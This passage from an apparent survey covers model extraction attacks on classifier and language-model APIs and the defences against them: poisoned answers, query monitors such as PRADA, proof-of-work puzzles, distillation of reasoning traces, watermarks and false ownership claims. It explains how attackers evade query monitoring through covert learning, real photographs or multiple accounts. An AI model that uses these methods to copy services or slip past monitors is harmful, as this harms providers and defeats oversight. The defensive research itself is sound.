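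But the flower classifier was 98.2% accurate without a defence, so honest customers would have lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy in that comparison. Kariyappa and Qureshi also report settings that reduced accuracy for customers by less than 0.5% and a copy's accuracy by up to 40%. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports that varying the threshold on a CIFAR-10 classifier lowered its accuracy from 91.56% to 91.23% at the mildest setting and 85.14% at the strictest.

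An average also hides the fact that the wrong answers go to customers with unusual inputs, such as a blurred photograph or a rare variety of flower. The API does not warn them that an answer is false. With a medical classifier, unusual inputs may be the ones for which the customer most needs a reliable answer.

An attacker could try to keep only the confident answers, which are more likely to be genuine. Kariyappa and Qureshi expected this to require many more queries, because few of the attacker's images would get a genuine answer. They also suggested making the false answers look equally confident. They designed the defence for an attacker without relevant data, so someone copying a flower classifier with pictures of flowers would receive mostly genuine answers.

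### Targets trained to be bad teachers

The two previous defences alter answers after the target has produced them. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, built the misleading probabilities into the target itself, which they called a "nasty teacher". They first trained a normal classifier *M* and then a second classifier *N* of the same design, minimising

cross-entropy(*N*, correct labels) − ωτ² · KL(*N*, *M*),

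where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, softened with temperature τ. The first term keeps *N* accurate. The second rewards it for disagreeing with the normal classifier, and the weight ω sets how much this matters. The resulting model still gives most images the right label, but it also gives high probabilities to a few unrelated classes. A picture of a dog might score highly for bird, for instance, which teaches a copy a false similarity.

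The table compares copies trained with a normal target, with a nasty target, and with no target. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and Tiny-ImageNet has 200.

| Data | Target's accuracy, normal / nasty | Copy's network | Copy trained without a target | With the normal target | With the nasty target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.13% / 94.56% | Five-layer network | 86.64% | 87.75% | 82.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.44% / 77.42% | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17% | 74.24% | 64.49% |
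| CIFAR-100 | 77.44% / 77.42% | MobileNetV2 | 69.12% | 73.11% | 3.45% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 58.73% / 57.77% | ResNet-18 | 58.73% | 61.45% | 44.73% |

In these tests, the copies learned from the target's own training images and their correct labels as well as from its answers. An attacker with this data could ignore the target and get the accuracy in the fourth column. By that comparison, the defence removes only the accuracy that a normal target would have added, at most 4.3 percentage points in the main tests. An attacker who lacks the correct labels can use the target's top class as the label instead, and it is right almost as often as without the defence.

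In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) showed that the altered probabilities were still useful. One of their methods softens the probabilities much more than usual, which flattens the false peaks and makes the smaller differences between classes visible again, and then combines them with the correct labels. The other trains a series of models to give answers that differ from the nasty teacher's and from each other's, then averages their answers. The average resembles a normal target's answers.

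Jandial and colleagues report that these methods improved learning from nasty teachers by up to 68.63%. They also used their findings to propose a stronger version of the defence. Others had already got around the original defence by changing the copy's architecture. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) has since revived the idea for language models.

### Looking for extraction in the queries

With query monitoring, the API answers normally until an account's queries look suspicious. Early monitors for decision trees estimated how much of the input space an account had explored. This approach doesn't work for neural networks, whose inputs have far more dimensions, and it might also flag honest customers with varied data.

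Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, looked instead at the distances between an account's queries. Distances between random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The researchers expected the same of ordinary queries, but not of queries that an attacker generates from earlier ones, because the attack controls how far apart they are. In the method of Papernot and colleagues, for example, a step of 0.1 in each of 784 pixels puts nearly every new image 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its source, so the distances cluster at a few values.

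PRADA works as follows:

1. For each new query, measure the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same account that the target put in the same class. To save memory, PRADA compares the query only with a selection of earlier ones.
2. After 100 queries, discard extreme distances and apply the Shapiro–Wilk test to the rest. Its result, *W*, is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve and lower when they don't.
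3. Raise an alarm if *W* is below a threshold δ, and repeat the test with each new query.

The provider can then block the account or start returning the second or third most likely class.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on classifiers for handwritten digits and traffic signs. They used the line-search attack of Tramèr and colleagues, the method of Papernot and colleagues, and two attacks of their own, T-RND and COLOR. The table shows how many queries each attack made before PRADA raised an alarm.

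| Target | Threshold δ | False alarms | Tramèr and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1% (one group of users excluded) | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

PRADA raised most alarms soon after the attack switched from its starting images to generated ones. It detected the line-search attack later because that attack began with 5,000 random queries, but the copy was still poor by then. T-RND escaped detection at the lower thresholds because its large steps happened to produce distances like those between real traffic signs.

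Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught T-RND but produced many false alarms for one simulated group of honest users, which the last row therefore excludes. This group simulated self-driving cars that photograph the same sign repeatedly as they approach it. Their pictures form clusters, and distances are small within clusters but larger between them, so the distribution is not a bell curve. A provider therefore has to set the threshold for each service and may not find one that works. The defence needs only 1 to 30 megabytes of memory per account for image classifiers.

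### Ordinary photographs and extra accounts

PRADA detects generated queries, but a copier can use real photographs, as *Knockoff Nets* and *Copycat CNN* did. Photographs from one collection can produce the same bell curve as a customer's queries. In *D-ADD*'s tests, PRADA could not distinguish ordinary use from attacks that sent CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier or pictures of clothing to a digit classifier. *D-ADD* also found PRADA unsuitable for detecting attacks that generate images without any data.

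A monitor could check whether incoming photographs suit the classifier's task, as Adaptive Misinformation does. Atli and colleagues used this check against Knockoff Nets. But Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* that such detectors assume the provider has examples of what the attacker will send. These detectors also can't catch an attacker who sends the same kind of pictures as customers do.

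PRADA also judges each account by itself. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts could get around it, even with generated queries. Catching such an attacker requires linking the accounts, which became a central problem when companies reported large campaigns against language models.

The PRADA paper also considered an attacker with a single account who adds useless queries to make the distances look normal. It estimated that this would take at least three to ten useless queries for every useful one, and the simple methods it tested for making them all failed. PRADA could therefore force an attacker who generates queries to send many more of them, but an attacker with real photographs would have no reason to generate queries.

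### Quotas, prices and puzzles

A provider can also limit or charge for queries without judging whether they are part of an attack. The effect depends heavily on the attack. With a quota of 1,000 queries a day, an attacker with one account would need almost 55 years to send the 20 million queries that Truong and colleagues used to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, but only two months to send the 60,000 used in Knockoff Nets. Sixty accounts could send those 60,000 in a day. A quota low enough to stop the most efficient attacks would also exclude many businesses, and a higher price for every query would burden honest customers too.

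Dziedzic and colleagues designed a defence that makes users solve a computational puzzle before the API releases its answer. The puzzle gets harder when an account's queries look unusually informative, but the answers remain correct. Computer scientists had proposed such puzzles, known as proof of work, in 1993 as a way to deter junk email.

The scheme uses a version of HashCash, the type of puzzle behind bitcoin mining. The server sends a string of characters, and the user has to add an ending to it. A hash function turns the combined text into a number that looks random, and that number must start with *k* zero bits. The only practical way to find a working ending is trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, or about a million when *k* is 20, but the server can check a solution with a single calculation.

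To set *k*, the server estimates how much each query reveals. It sends the query to a group of models trained on separate parts of the provider's data and counts their votes. The query gets a low score if nearly all of them agree, because the answer then reveals little about any one part of the data, and a high score if they disagree. The scoring method comes from differential privacy. The server adds up each account's scores and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

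The table shows the time needed to send all the queries and receive the answers, with and without puzzles. "Ordinary user" means someone who sends random images from the target's own task. The last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers.

| Target | User or attack | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary user | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
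| Digits | Knockoff Nets | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Digits | Generated images, no data | 2 million | 4 hours | 3.2 days | 95.2% |
| Digits | MixMatch | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated images, no data | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
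| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

The puzzles slowed Knockoff Nets by a factor of 289 on digits and 174 on CIFAR-10, but slowed ordinary users by less than a quarter. However, they hardly affected the attack that produced the best copy, which used MixMatch, a training method that learns from unlabelled images as well as labelled ones. This attacker had images from the target's own task, so its queries were the same as an ordinary customer's and the server treated it like one.

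The large factors are also a weaker deterrent than they appear, because a day of solving puzzles is little work for a copy of a valuable model, although the provider could make the puzzles harder. Attackers with fast hardware can solve the puzzles sooner than customers with slow machines, and the puzzles waste electricity. The figures for ordinary users assume that customers send typical images in random order, so a customer with difficult or unusual images might face much longer delays.

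Using multiple accounts could weaken this scheme too, since the work it requires for a query depends on the account's running total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested setting the work for each query separately, so that splitting an attack across accounts would not reduce it, but they left testing this to future research. They also tested attackers who picked queries estimated to reveal little information. This made the copies less accurate in most cases. Even an attacker who knew exactly how much the scheme calculated each query would reveal gained little, because the values were similar among relevant images.

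### A mathematical limit on monitoring

Attackers kept finding ways to avoid the new signs of extraction that researchers identified in queries. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, asked whether someone could learn a function by querying it while an observer who saw every query and answer learned almost nothing. They were mainly interested in laboratories that run experiments for drug companies, but the observer could also be a provider's query monitor.

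Learning is defined as covert if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the learner's carefully chosen queries and their answers from those produced by a simulation that has only random examples of the function and no information about the learner's goal. This must hold even if the observer has other information about the function, which matters for APIs because a provider knows its own model.

The result depends on the assumption that learning parity with noise is hard. A parity function adds up a hidden subset of its input bits and reports whether the sum is odd (1) or even (0). Anyone with enough correct examples can identify the subset by solving linear equations. If some answers are randomly wrong, nobody knows an efficient method. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on this problem, but nobody has proved that it is hard.

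The learner uses the problem to disguise each question. For example, suppose a function takes four bits and returns the parity of the first and third. The learner could submit the input 1000 to find out whether the first bit matters, but doesn't want to ask openly.

1. The learner asks about some random inputs. Say that 0110 gives 1 and 1101 gives 1.
2. The learner secretly selects some of these inputs, here both, and adds them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The result, 1011, is the mask.
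3. Adding the mask to the real question gives 1000 + 1011 = 0011. The learner sends this and receives 1.
4. For a parity function, the answer to a sum of inputs is the sum of the answers. The learner subtracts the two known answers, which is the same as adding them here, and gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. The first bit matters.

An observer could undo this mask by working out which inputs the learner had added together, so the real method flips a few random bits of each mask. Finding the combination then becomes an instance of learning parity with noise, and the masked question looks like a random string. The flipped bits occasionally spoil an answer, but the learner can compensate by asking more questions.

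Canetti and Karchmer proved that this works for noisy parity functions and, under a stronger version of the assumption, for decision trees of moderate size with yes/no features. With decision trees, the learner can't decode each answer separately, so it combines many answers to find which small groups of features have the most influence, and builds an approximation of the tree from those groups.

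For these models, an efficient monitor must flag a customer who sends random inputs almost as often as it flags the attacker. Better statistics would not help, because any test that reliably told the two apart would also solve the noisy parity problem. The proof applies only to models that are hard to learn from random examples. If random examples are enough to copy a model, an attacker can send ordinary inputs, which leaves no unusual queries to detect.

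The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and it leaves several kinds of defence possible. The masked queries resemble random strings of bits rather than plausible photographs or sentences, so a service whose real customers never send random inputs could reject them. The method hides the purpose of the queries but not their number, so a quota could still stop the attack. A provider could also change the answers. Canetti and Karchmer extended their method so that a learner with some genuine examples can detect altered answers, but that learner may then have to give up without a copy. A provider can also investigate who is behind an account, which the queries alone may never reveal.

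## Imitating language models, 2019 to 2025

Most people who copy a language model start with a public model pretrained on huge amounts of text (the base model) and continue its training on the target's answers (fine-tuning). A copy that does well therefore gets some of its ability from the target and some from the base model. Experiments since 2019 have given very different impressions of how much the target contributes.

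### Nonsense questions for BERT

Many text services of the late 2010s were built on BERT, a language model that Google had made public. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT for four tasks and then tried to copy the resulting models without using any examples from those tasks. Their attacker sent the models either random words or text based on Wikipedia, and fine-tuned another BERT on the answers. The questions were nonsense even when the passages were real Wikipedia text, because the attacker made them by drawing words at random from the passage, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark.

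The table gives accuracy for every task except finding an answer in a passage, which uses an F1 score. This score, out of 100, measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. The costs are estimates based on Google's prices for similar services.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Target | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
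| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answering yes/no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |
| Answering yes/no questions | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% |

Always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. The $5 copy gained only about a third of the target's advantage over that strategy, and the $516 copy gained about three quarters. Withholding the probabilities hardly helped the target's owner, since copies trained on labels alone lost less than one percentage point on the three tasks with a fixed set of answers.

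People could make little sense of the queries. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the passage model and picked nonsense questions on which all five agreed. Three human annotators gave the same answer as the models only 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 77% for real questions.

Nonsense was enough because the copy already had a good representation of language. To check this, Krishna and colleagues trained QANet, a network without BERT's kind of pretraining. It could do the task, scoring 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to real questions, but it scored only 55.9 with random words and 58.9 with Wikipedia text. Copying worked better with XLNet, a stronger base model that outperformed BERT on many tasks. Trained on the same Wikipedia queries, it scored 89.2, 3.1 points more than the BERT copy.

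The copies were much less faithful on unusual inputs. On new nonsense questions of the kind used in training, the copies' answers overlapped with the passage model's by only 50.5 to 59.2 points. Krishna and colleagues also trained a detector that recognised about 99% of the nonsense queries, but an attacker who had real questions could send those instead.

### Copying Google, Bing and Systran

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied three commercial translation services without a pretrained base model. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a new network on the German translations. BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many words and phrases it shares with a human one.

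| Service | News: original | News: copy | Talks: original | Talks: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

The result was similar for Nepali to English, where human translations to train on are scarce. A copy of Google's system scored 22.0, compared with 22.1 for the original and 15.1 for the best public system. These copies learned translation from the services' answers, so a target's text can transfer a whole skill if the skill is narrow and there is enough text.

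The 4.5 million English sentences contained about 641 million characters. Translating them through the official APIs would have cost $12,803 at Google and $6,000 at Bing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that collecting translations from a service's free demonstration page would cost as little as $10 in computer time. These figures exclude the cost of training.

Copies also helped attackers find inputs that fooled the original systems. Wallace and colleagues searched their copies for small changes to a sentence that reversed the meaning of one word in the translation, then tried the same changes on the real services. The changes worked 22% of the time on Google, 12% on Bing and 23% on Systran. In one case, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google translate the temperature as 22°C. Attacks developed on an ordinary model trained on public translations worked less often on Google,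 8.8% of the time.

Wallace and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the three companies and proposed a defence based on Prediction Poisoning. The defence generates 100 alternative translations of each sentence and picks, from those close to the original, the one that would most mislead a copy's training. In a test, this cut the copy's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the target's from 34.6 to 33.8. The copy kept most of its ability, and the defence required far more computation for every answer.

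### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Copying ChatGPT is a much larger task, because people use it for almost anything. In early 2023, several groups tried to do so by fine-tuning LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, on text from OpenAI's models. The best-known results were Stanford's Alpaca and the chatbot Vicuna. Vicuna's developers reported that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4. Such reports persuaded many in the industry that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage.

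Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The general dataset combined about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, about 27,000 published answers and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. They didn't have to query ChatGPT for it, because users had already posted their conversations online. A separate dataset covered a single task, answering short factual questions like those in the Natural Questions benchmark. It contained 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote, modelled on ten examples.

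About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the workers', though they favored ChatGPT slightly more.

The benchmarks contradicted the raters. Training on the general conversations produced no improvement in factual knowledge, programming or exam questions, and made some scores worse. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, the results were:

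| Base model | Before imitation | After general conversations | After 6,000 factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did so only 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, the copy did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second ChatGPT reply. The share of replies with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the copy's answer to a technical question had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Raters without expertise could easily miss such errors, and the researchers had left out programming prompts because crowd workers could not reliably judge the answers.

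The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style and also learned to decline some requests much as it does, so their replies became less toxic as training went on.

Benchmark scores improved steadily as the base model grew, but adding imitation data improved them little. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, which uses roughly a thousand times as much text as fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. If the target's answers contain facts that the base model never learned, fine-tuning may even teach it to guess confidently. This view of fine-tuning would also plausibly explain why training on the 6,000 factual answers succeeded. That few answers could hardly have contained most of the facts in the benchmark, so the copy probably learned mainly how to give short answers from knowledge it already had.

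This meant that imitation posed little risk to a company whose base model was much stronger than its rivals' models. A company that had fine-tuned a public model on private data was more exposed, because an attacker could start from the same public model. Gudibande and colleagues had tested only simple methods of collecting data and training on it, and they acknowledged that more advanced methods might work better.

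### Large gains from reasoning traces

Two projects from January 2025 seemed to overturn this conclusion, at least for mathematics. Both trained copies on reasoning traces instead of ordinary chat replies.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a reasoning model called R1 using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company then fine-tuned smaller public models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so this was not an attack, but the fine-tuning used only text that an outsider could also have collected from an API that showed the model's reasoning traces.

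Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used far fewer examples in *s1* (2025). They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and obtained a reasoning trace and an answer for each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They then removed questions that either of two public models could solve, and chose 1,000 that covered many subjects and tended to have long traces. Fine-tuning Alibaba's public model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips.

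The table compares the copies with their targets on three tests: 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 500 other competition problems (MATH-500) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). s1 started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. DeepSeek's copy started from a different Qwen model of the same size, for which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the closest available substitute.

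| Model | Examples from the target | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, made to reason for longer | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (target of s1) | – | 60.0% | – | – |
| R1 copy, 32 billion parameters | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 (target of the copy above) | – | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

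On AIME, s1 closed 70% of the gap between its base model and Gemini, but the test is short, so this meant solving 15 problems instead of 8. DeepSeek's copy closed about 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME but only 58% on the science questions.

The difference between subjects was greater for the smallest copy of R1, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading general-purpose models of 2024. On the science questions it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9% and Claude's 65.0%. Training on R1's text had made a very small model good at competition mathematics but had not given it the broader knowledge of a large model.

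The third row of the table adds budget forcing, in which the researchers added the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning. The model often went on to find its mistake. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that accuracy can rise with the length of reasoning whether or not a model has learned from another model's reasoning traces, mainly because cutting the reasoning short lowers the score. This doesn't explain s1's rise from 26.7% to 50.0%, which came before the researchers made it reason for longer.

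### Whether the results conflict

Muennighoff and colleagues succeeded where Gudibande and colleagues had failed, but drew much the same lesson. They suggest that the base model had already been pretrained on a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated an ability it had. Two of their results fit this explanation. Only 53.6% of the examples reached the correct answer, so the copy can't have been learning mainly from correct solutions. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for the 1,000, which is not a clear improvement on a 30-question test.

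The choice of examples mattered, however. When the researchers picked 1,000 examples for variety alone, ignoring difficulty, the MATH-500 score still rose to 91.2%, but the AIME score was 26.7%, the same as before training. The lack of improvement on AIME, the harder test, suggests that not every set of traces can activate the ability.

DeepSeek's work gives stronger evidence that the traces themselves add something. The company trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without any text from R1. It reached 47.0% on AIME, while the copy trained on R1's text reached 72.6%. Longer or better reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap.

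The 2025 experiments also differed from the 2023 ones in the abilities they tried to copy. ShareGPT conversations cover everything from brainstorming to programming, and Gudibande and colleagues tested whether training on them improved abilities that few of the conversations exercised. The s1 examples were mostly hard mathematics problems, as were two of its three tests. In this respect, s1 was more like the 2023 experiment with 6,000 factual answers, which also worked. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes attacks on a model's overall functionality from attacks on particular behaviours.

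Reasoning traces were also richer training material than chat replies, which usually give only the finished answer. A trace includes the failed attempts, checks and corrections that led to the answer. An imitating model can learn this way of working from a modest number of examples and apply it to new problems, which it can't do with isolated facts.

Base models had also improved, and some may have been trained on the output of other companies' models before anyone fine-tuned them. DeepSeek, which US competitors have accused of deliberate copying, reports that the web pages used to pretrain R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The company says it did not intentionally add such text in the final stage of pretraining. A model can therefore gain abilities from another model through the public web, even if its developer never queries that model.

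The 2023 conclusion therefore still holds for broad knowledge, where a copy depends heavily on its base model, but it was too pessimistic about narrower skills such as mathematical reasoning. The 2025 experiments introduced better base models and reasoning traces at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

### Evidence from 2026

*D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) later tested how closely a smaller model could match a stronger one without any change to its weights. The experiment compared the two models' attempts at a task, turned the differences into written advice, and gave the smaller model this advice to read whenever it did the task. On spreadsheet work, chess puzzles and a simulated household, the advice closed 75% to 95% of the gap between the two models. Since the smaller model had no further training, it must already have had most of the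 ability it needed for these tasks. When the two models came from the same family, the smaller one also cost 5.7 to 8.3 times less to run per task.

A copy may also gain less from imitation when its base model is stronger. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured the gains from a method that brings a copy's probabilities closer to the target's. On olympiad mathematics, a model with 0.6 billion parameters gained 4.3 percentage points and one with 1.7 billion gained 2.6. A model with 4 billion gained nothing, although it solved only 48% of the problems, and one with 8 billion lost a point. The R1 results don't show the same pattern, since DeepSeek's larger Qwen-based copies did better than its smaller ones. However, the two experiments used different training methods, and the R1 scores alone don't show how much each model gained.

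Much of this work relied on reasoning traces, which several providers now hide or replace with summaries. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that copies trained on summaries from commercial models still became noticeably more capable, even when the attacker did not try to select the most useful examples.

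## Showing after the fact that a model was copied, 2018 to 2026

An owner who can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it to a court, a regulator or a customer. The owner needs some behaviour that a copy would inherit and that an independently trained model would almost never show. A watermark is a behaviour the owner deliberately adds to the model or its answers for this purpose, while a fingerprint is one the model already has. The owner normally has to test the suspect model for either through queries, because its developer is unlikely to hand over the weights.

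### Secret triggers in image classifiers

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), by Adi and colleagues, describes how to watermark a classifier with a set of trigger images. The owner picks images unrelated to the classifier's task, gives each a random wrong label and trains the classifier to return those labels. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the triggers and counts the matches. With 100 triggers and 10 classes, an unrelated classifier would match about 10 labels by chance, so 60 matches would be hard to explain without copying.

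A trigger-based watermark can expose someone who steals a model's weights, because the stolen file contains the watermark. It often fails against imitation, because the copy is trained on the target's answers to ordinary images and not on the triggers. The target has also learned the triggers separately from its real task, so its answers to ordinary images contain little trace of them.

Researchers published two repairs in 2021. In one, called entangled watermarks, Jia and colleagues tied the watermark to the model's ordinary task. The owner takes real images of one class, adds a small pattern to each and labels them as another class. An extra term in the training loss makes the network represent these marked images and ordinary ones in similar ways. A copy that learns the ordinary task then tends to learn the response to the pattern too, and removing that response lowers the copy's accuracy.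 The watermark also takes some accuracy away from the owner's model.

DAWN, by Szyller and colleagues, alters the API and leaves the target model unchanged. The API returns wrong labels for a small fraction of queries and records them, so anyone who trains a model on its answers also trains it on those wrong labels. A secret key determines each wrong label, and nearly identical images get the same one, so an attacker cannot detect the wrong labels by comparing answers to similar images. Honest customers also receive some wrong labels. Since the owner can record which account received each one, finding the same wrong labels in a suspected copy could also identify the account that supplied its training data.

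### Traces of the owner's training data

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no watermark. A classifier usually places the examples it was trained on further from its decision boundary than new examples. A copy inherits some of this pattern through the target's answers, even if the copier never saw the training data. The owner tests for it in three steps:

1. Measure the distances to the target's decision boundary for private training examples and for public examples.
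2. Train a small model to judge from these distances whether an example was in the training set.
3. Apply the small model to the suspect's distances, and test whether the private examples score significantly differently from the public ones.

The test pools many examples, so the signal from each one can be weak. However, it works only if the owner's training data is private. If both developers trained on the same public images, an independently trained model could look like a copy.

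### False accusations

Most research on ownership tests examines whether a thief can escape them, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, examined whether a dishonest accuser could use them against an innocent developer. They found the same weakness in all 16 schemes they surveyed, because the accuser always chooses the inputs used to show that the suspect model behaves like the accuser's own.

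An accuser can make a false claim by using adversarial examples instead of planted secret labels. Such examples often fool other classifiers trained for the same task, so independent models give the same "secret" wrong answers. A timestamp doesn't prevent this, because the accuser can prepare and register the examples before the innocent model exists. The accuser needs only data similar to the other developer's. In realistic configurations, the attack worked against all five schemes that Liu and colleagues tested, including the four described above. The models they falsely claimed included the one behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image recognition service.

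The fifth scheme was a fingerprint made from adversarial examples that fool the target and its copies but not independent models. A dishonest accuser can skip the step that ensures the examples don't fool independent models. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims against three fingerprinting methods.

False claims are easy to make when the required share of matches is just above the scores of known independent models. A judge could make them difficult by basing the threshold on the scores of known copies instead, but a thief could then escape detection by altering the copy slightly. A match is therefore strong evidence only if someone other than the accuser can check how the accuser chose the triggers.

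### Watermarks in text

The owner of a language model can mark the text the model writes. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token determine a "green list" before the model writes each token. The list contains a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, and the model adds a small bonus to the logits of the tokens on it. The list changes from step to step, so no words become common enough for a reader to notice. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model.

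In a text of *T* tokens without the watermark, about γ*T* tokens should be green by chance. The detector measures how far the actual number, *g*, exceeds this in standard deviations:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

With *T* = 200 and γ = 0.25, the expected number of green tokens in unmarked text is 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If 80 tokens are green, *z* is 30/6.1, or about 4.9. Unmarked text has about a one in 450,000 chance of containing at least that many, by exact calculation. The same share in a 20-token text gives a *z* of only 1.5, so short passages are poor evidence.

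Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a related method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model normally uses a random number to choose among several plausible words. The watermark derives that number from a secret key and the preceding words, which leaves a pattern without favouring any word overall. Anthropic adopted it to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and does not present it as a defence against copying. The mark is sparser in code and factual passages, where the model has fewer equally good words to choose from, and it contains nothing that identifies the user. An outsider would need the key or access to the detector to check an accusation independently. Anthropic has given detector access to select enterprises for checking their own Claude outputs.

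### When a copy inherits the watermark

Finding the watermark in a text shows only where that text probably came from. The watermark can reveal copying only if it survives training and reappears in the copy's output. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen, and called the property radioactivity. A copy learns which words tend to follow which others, including the slight excess of words that the key favours.

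The inherited pattern can be very faint. If 26% of a copy's tokens were green instead of the expected 25%, the detector would need about 18,000 tokens to reach a *z* of 3.1, a level that unmarked text exceeds about once in 1,000 tests. The test by Sander and colleagues also counts only tokens that follow word sequences found in the target's watermarked text, and counts each combination of sequence and token once.

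In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) compared this test with a new one. For each row of the table, they trained 1,200 copies from 24 public models on watermarked mathematical reasoning. The table shows how many copies each test caught when it was set to flag one innocent model in 1,000.

| Preceding tokens that the watermark depends on | Test by Sander and colleagues | Test by Chang and colleagues |
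|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 79% |
| 2 | 12% | 66% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 45% |

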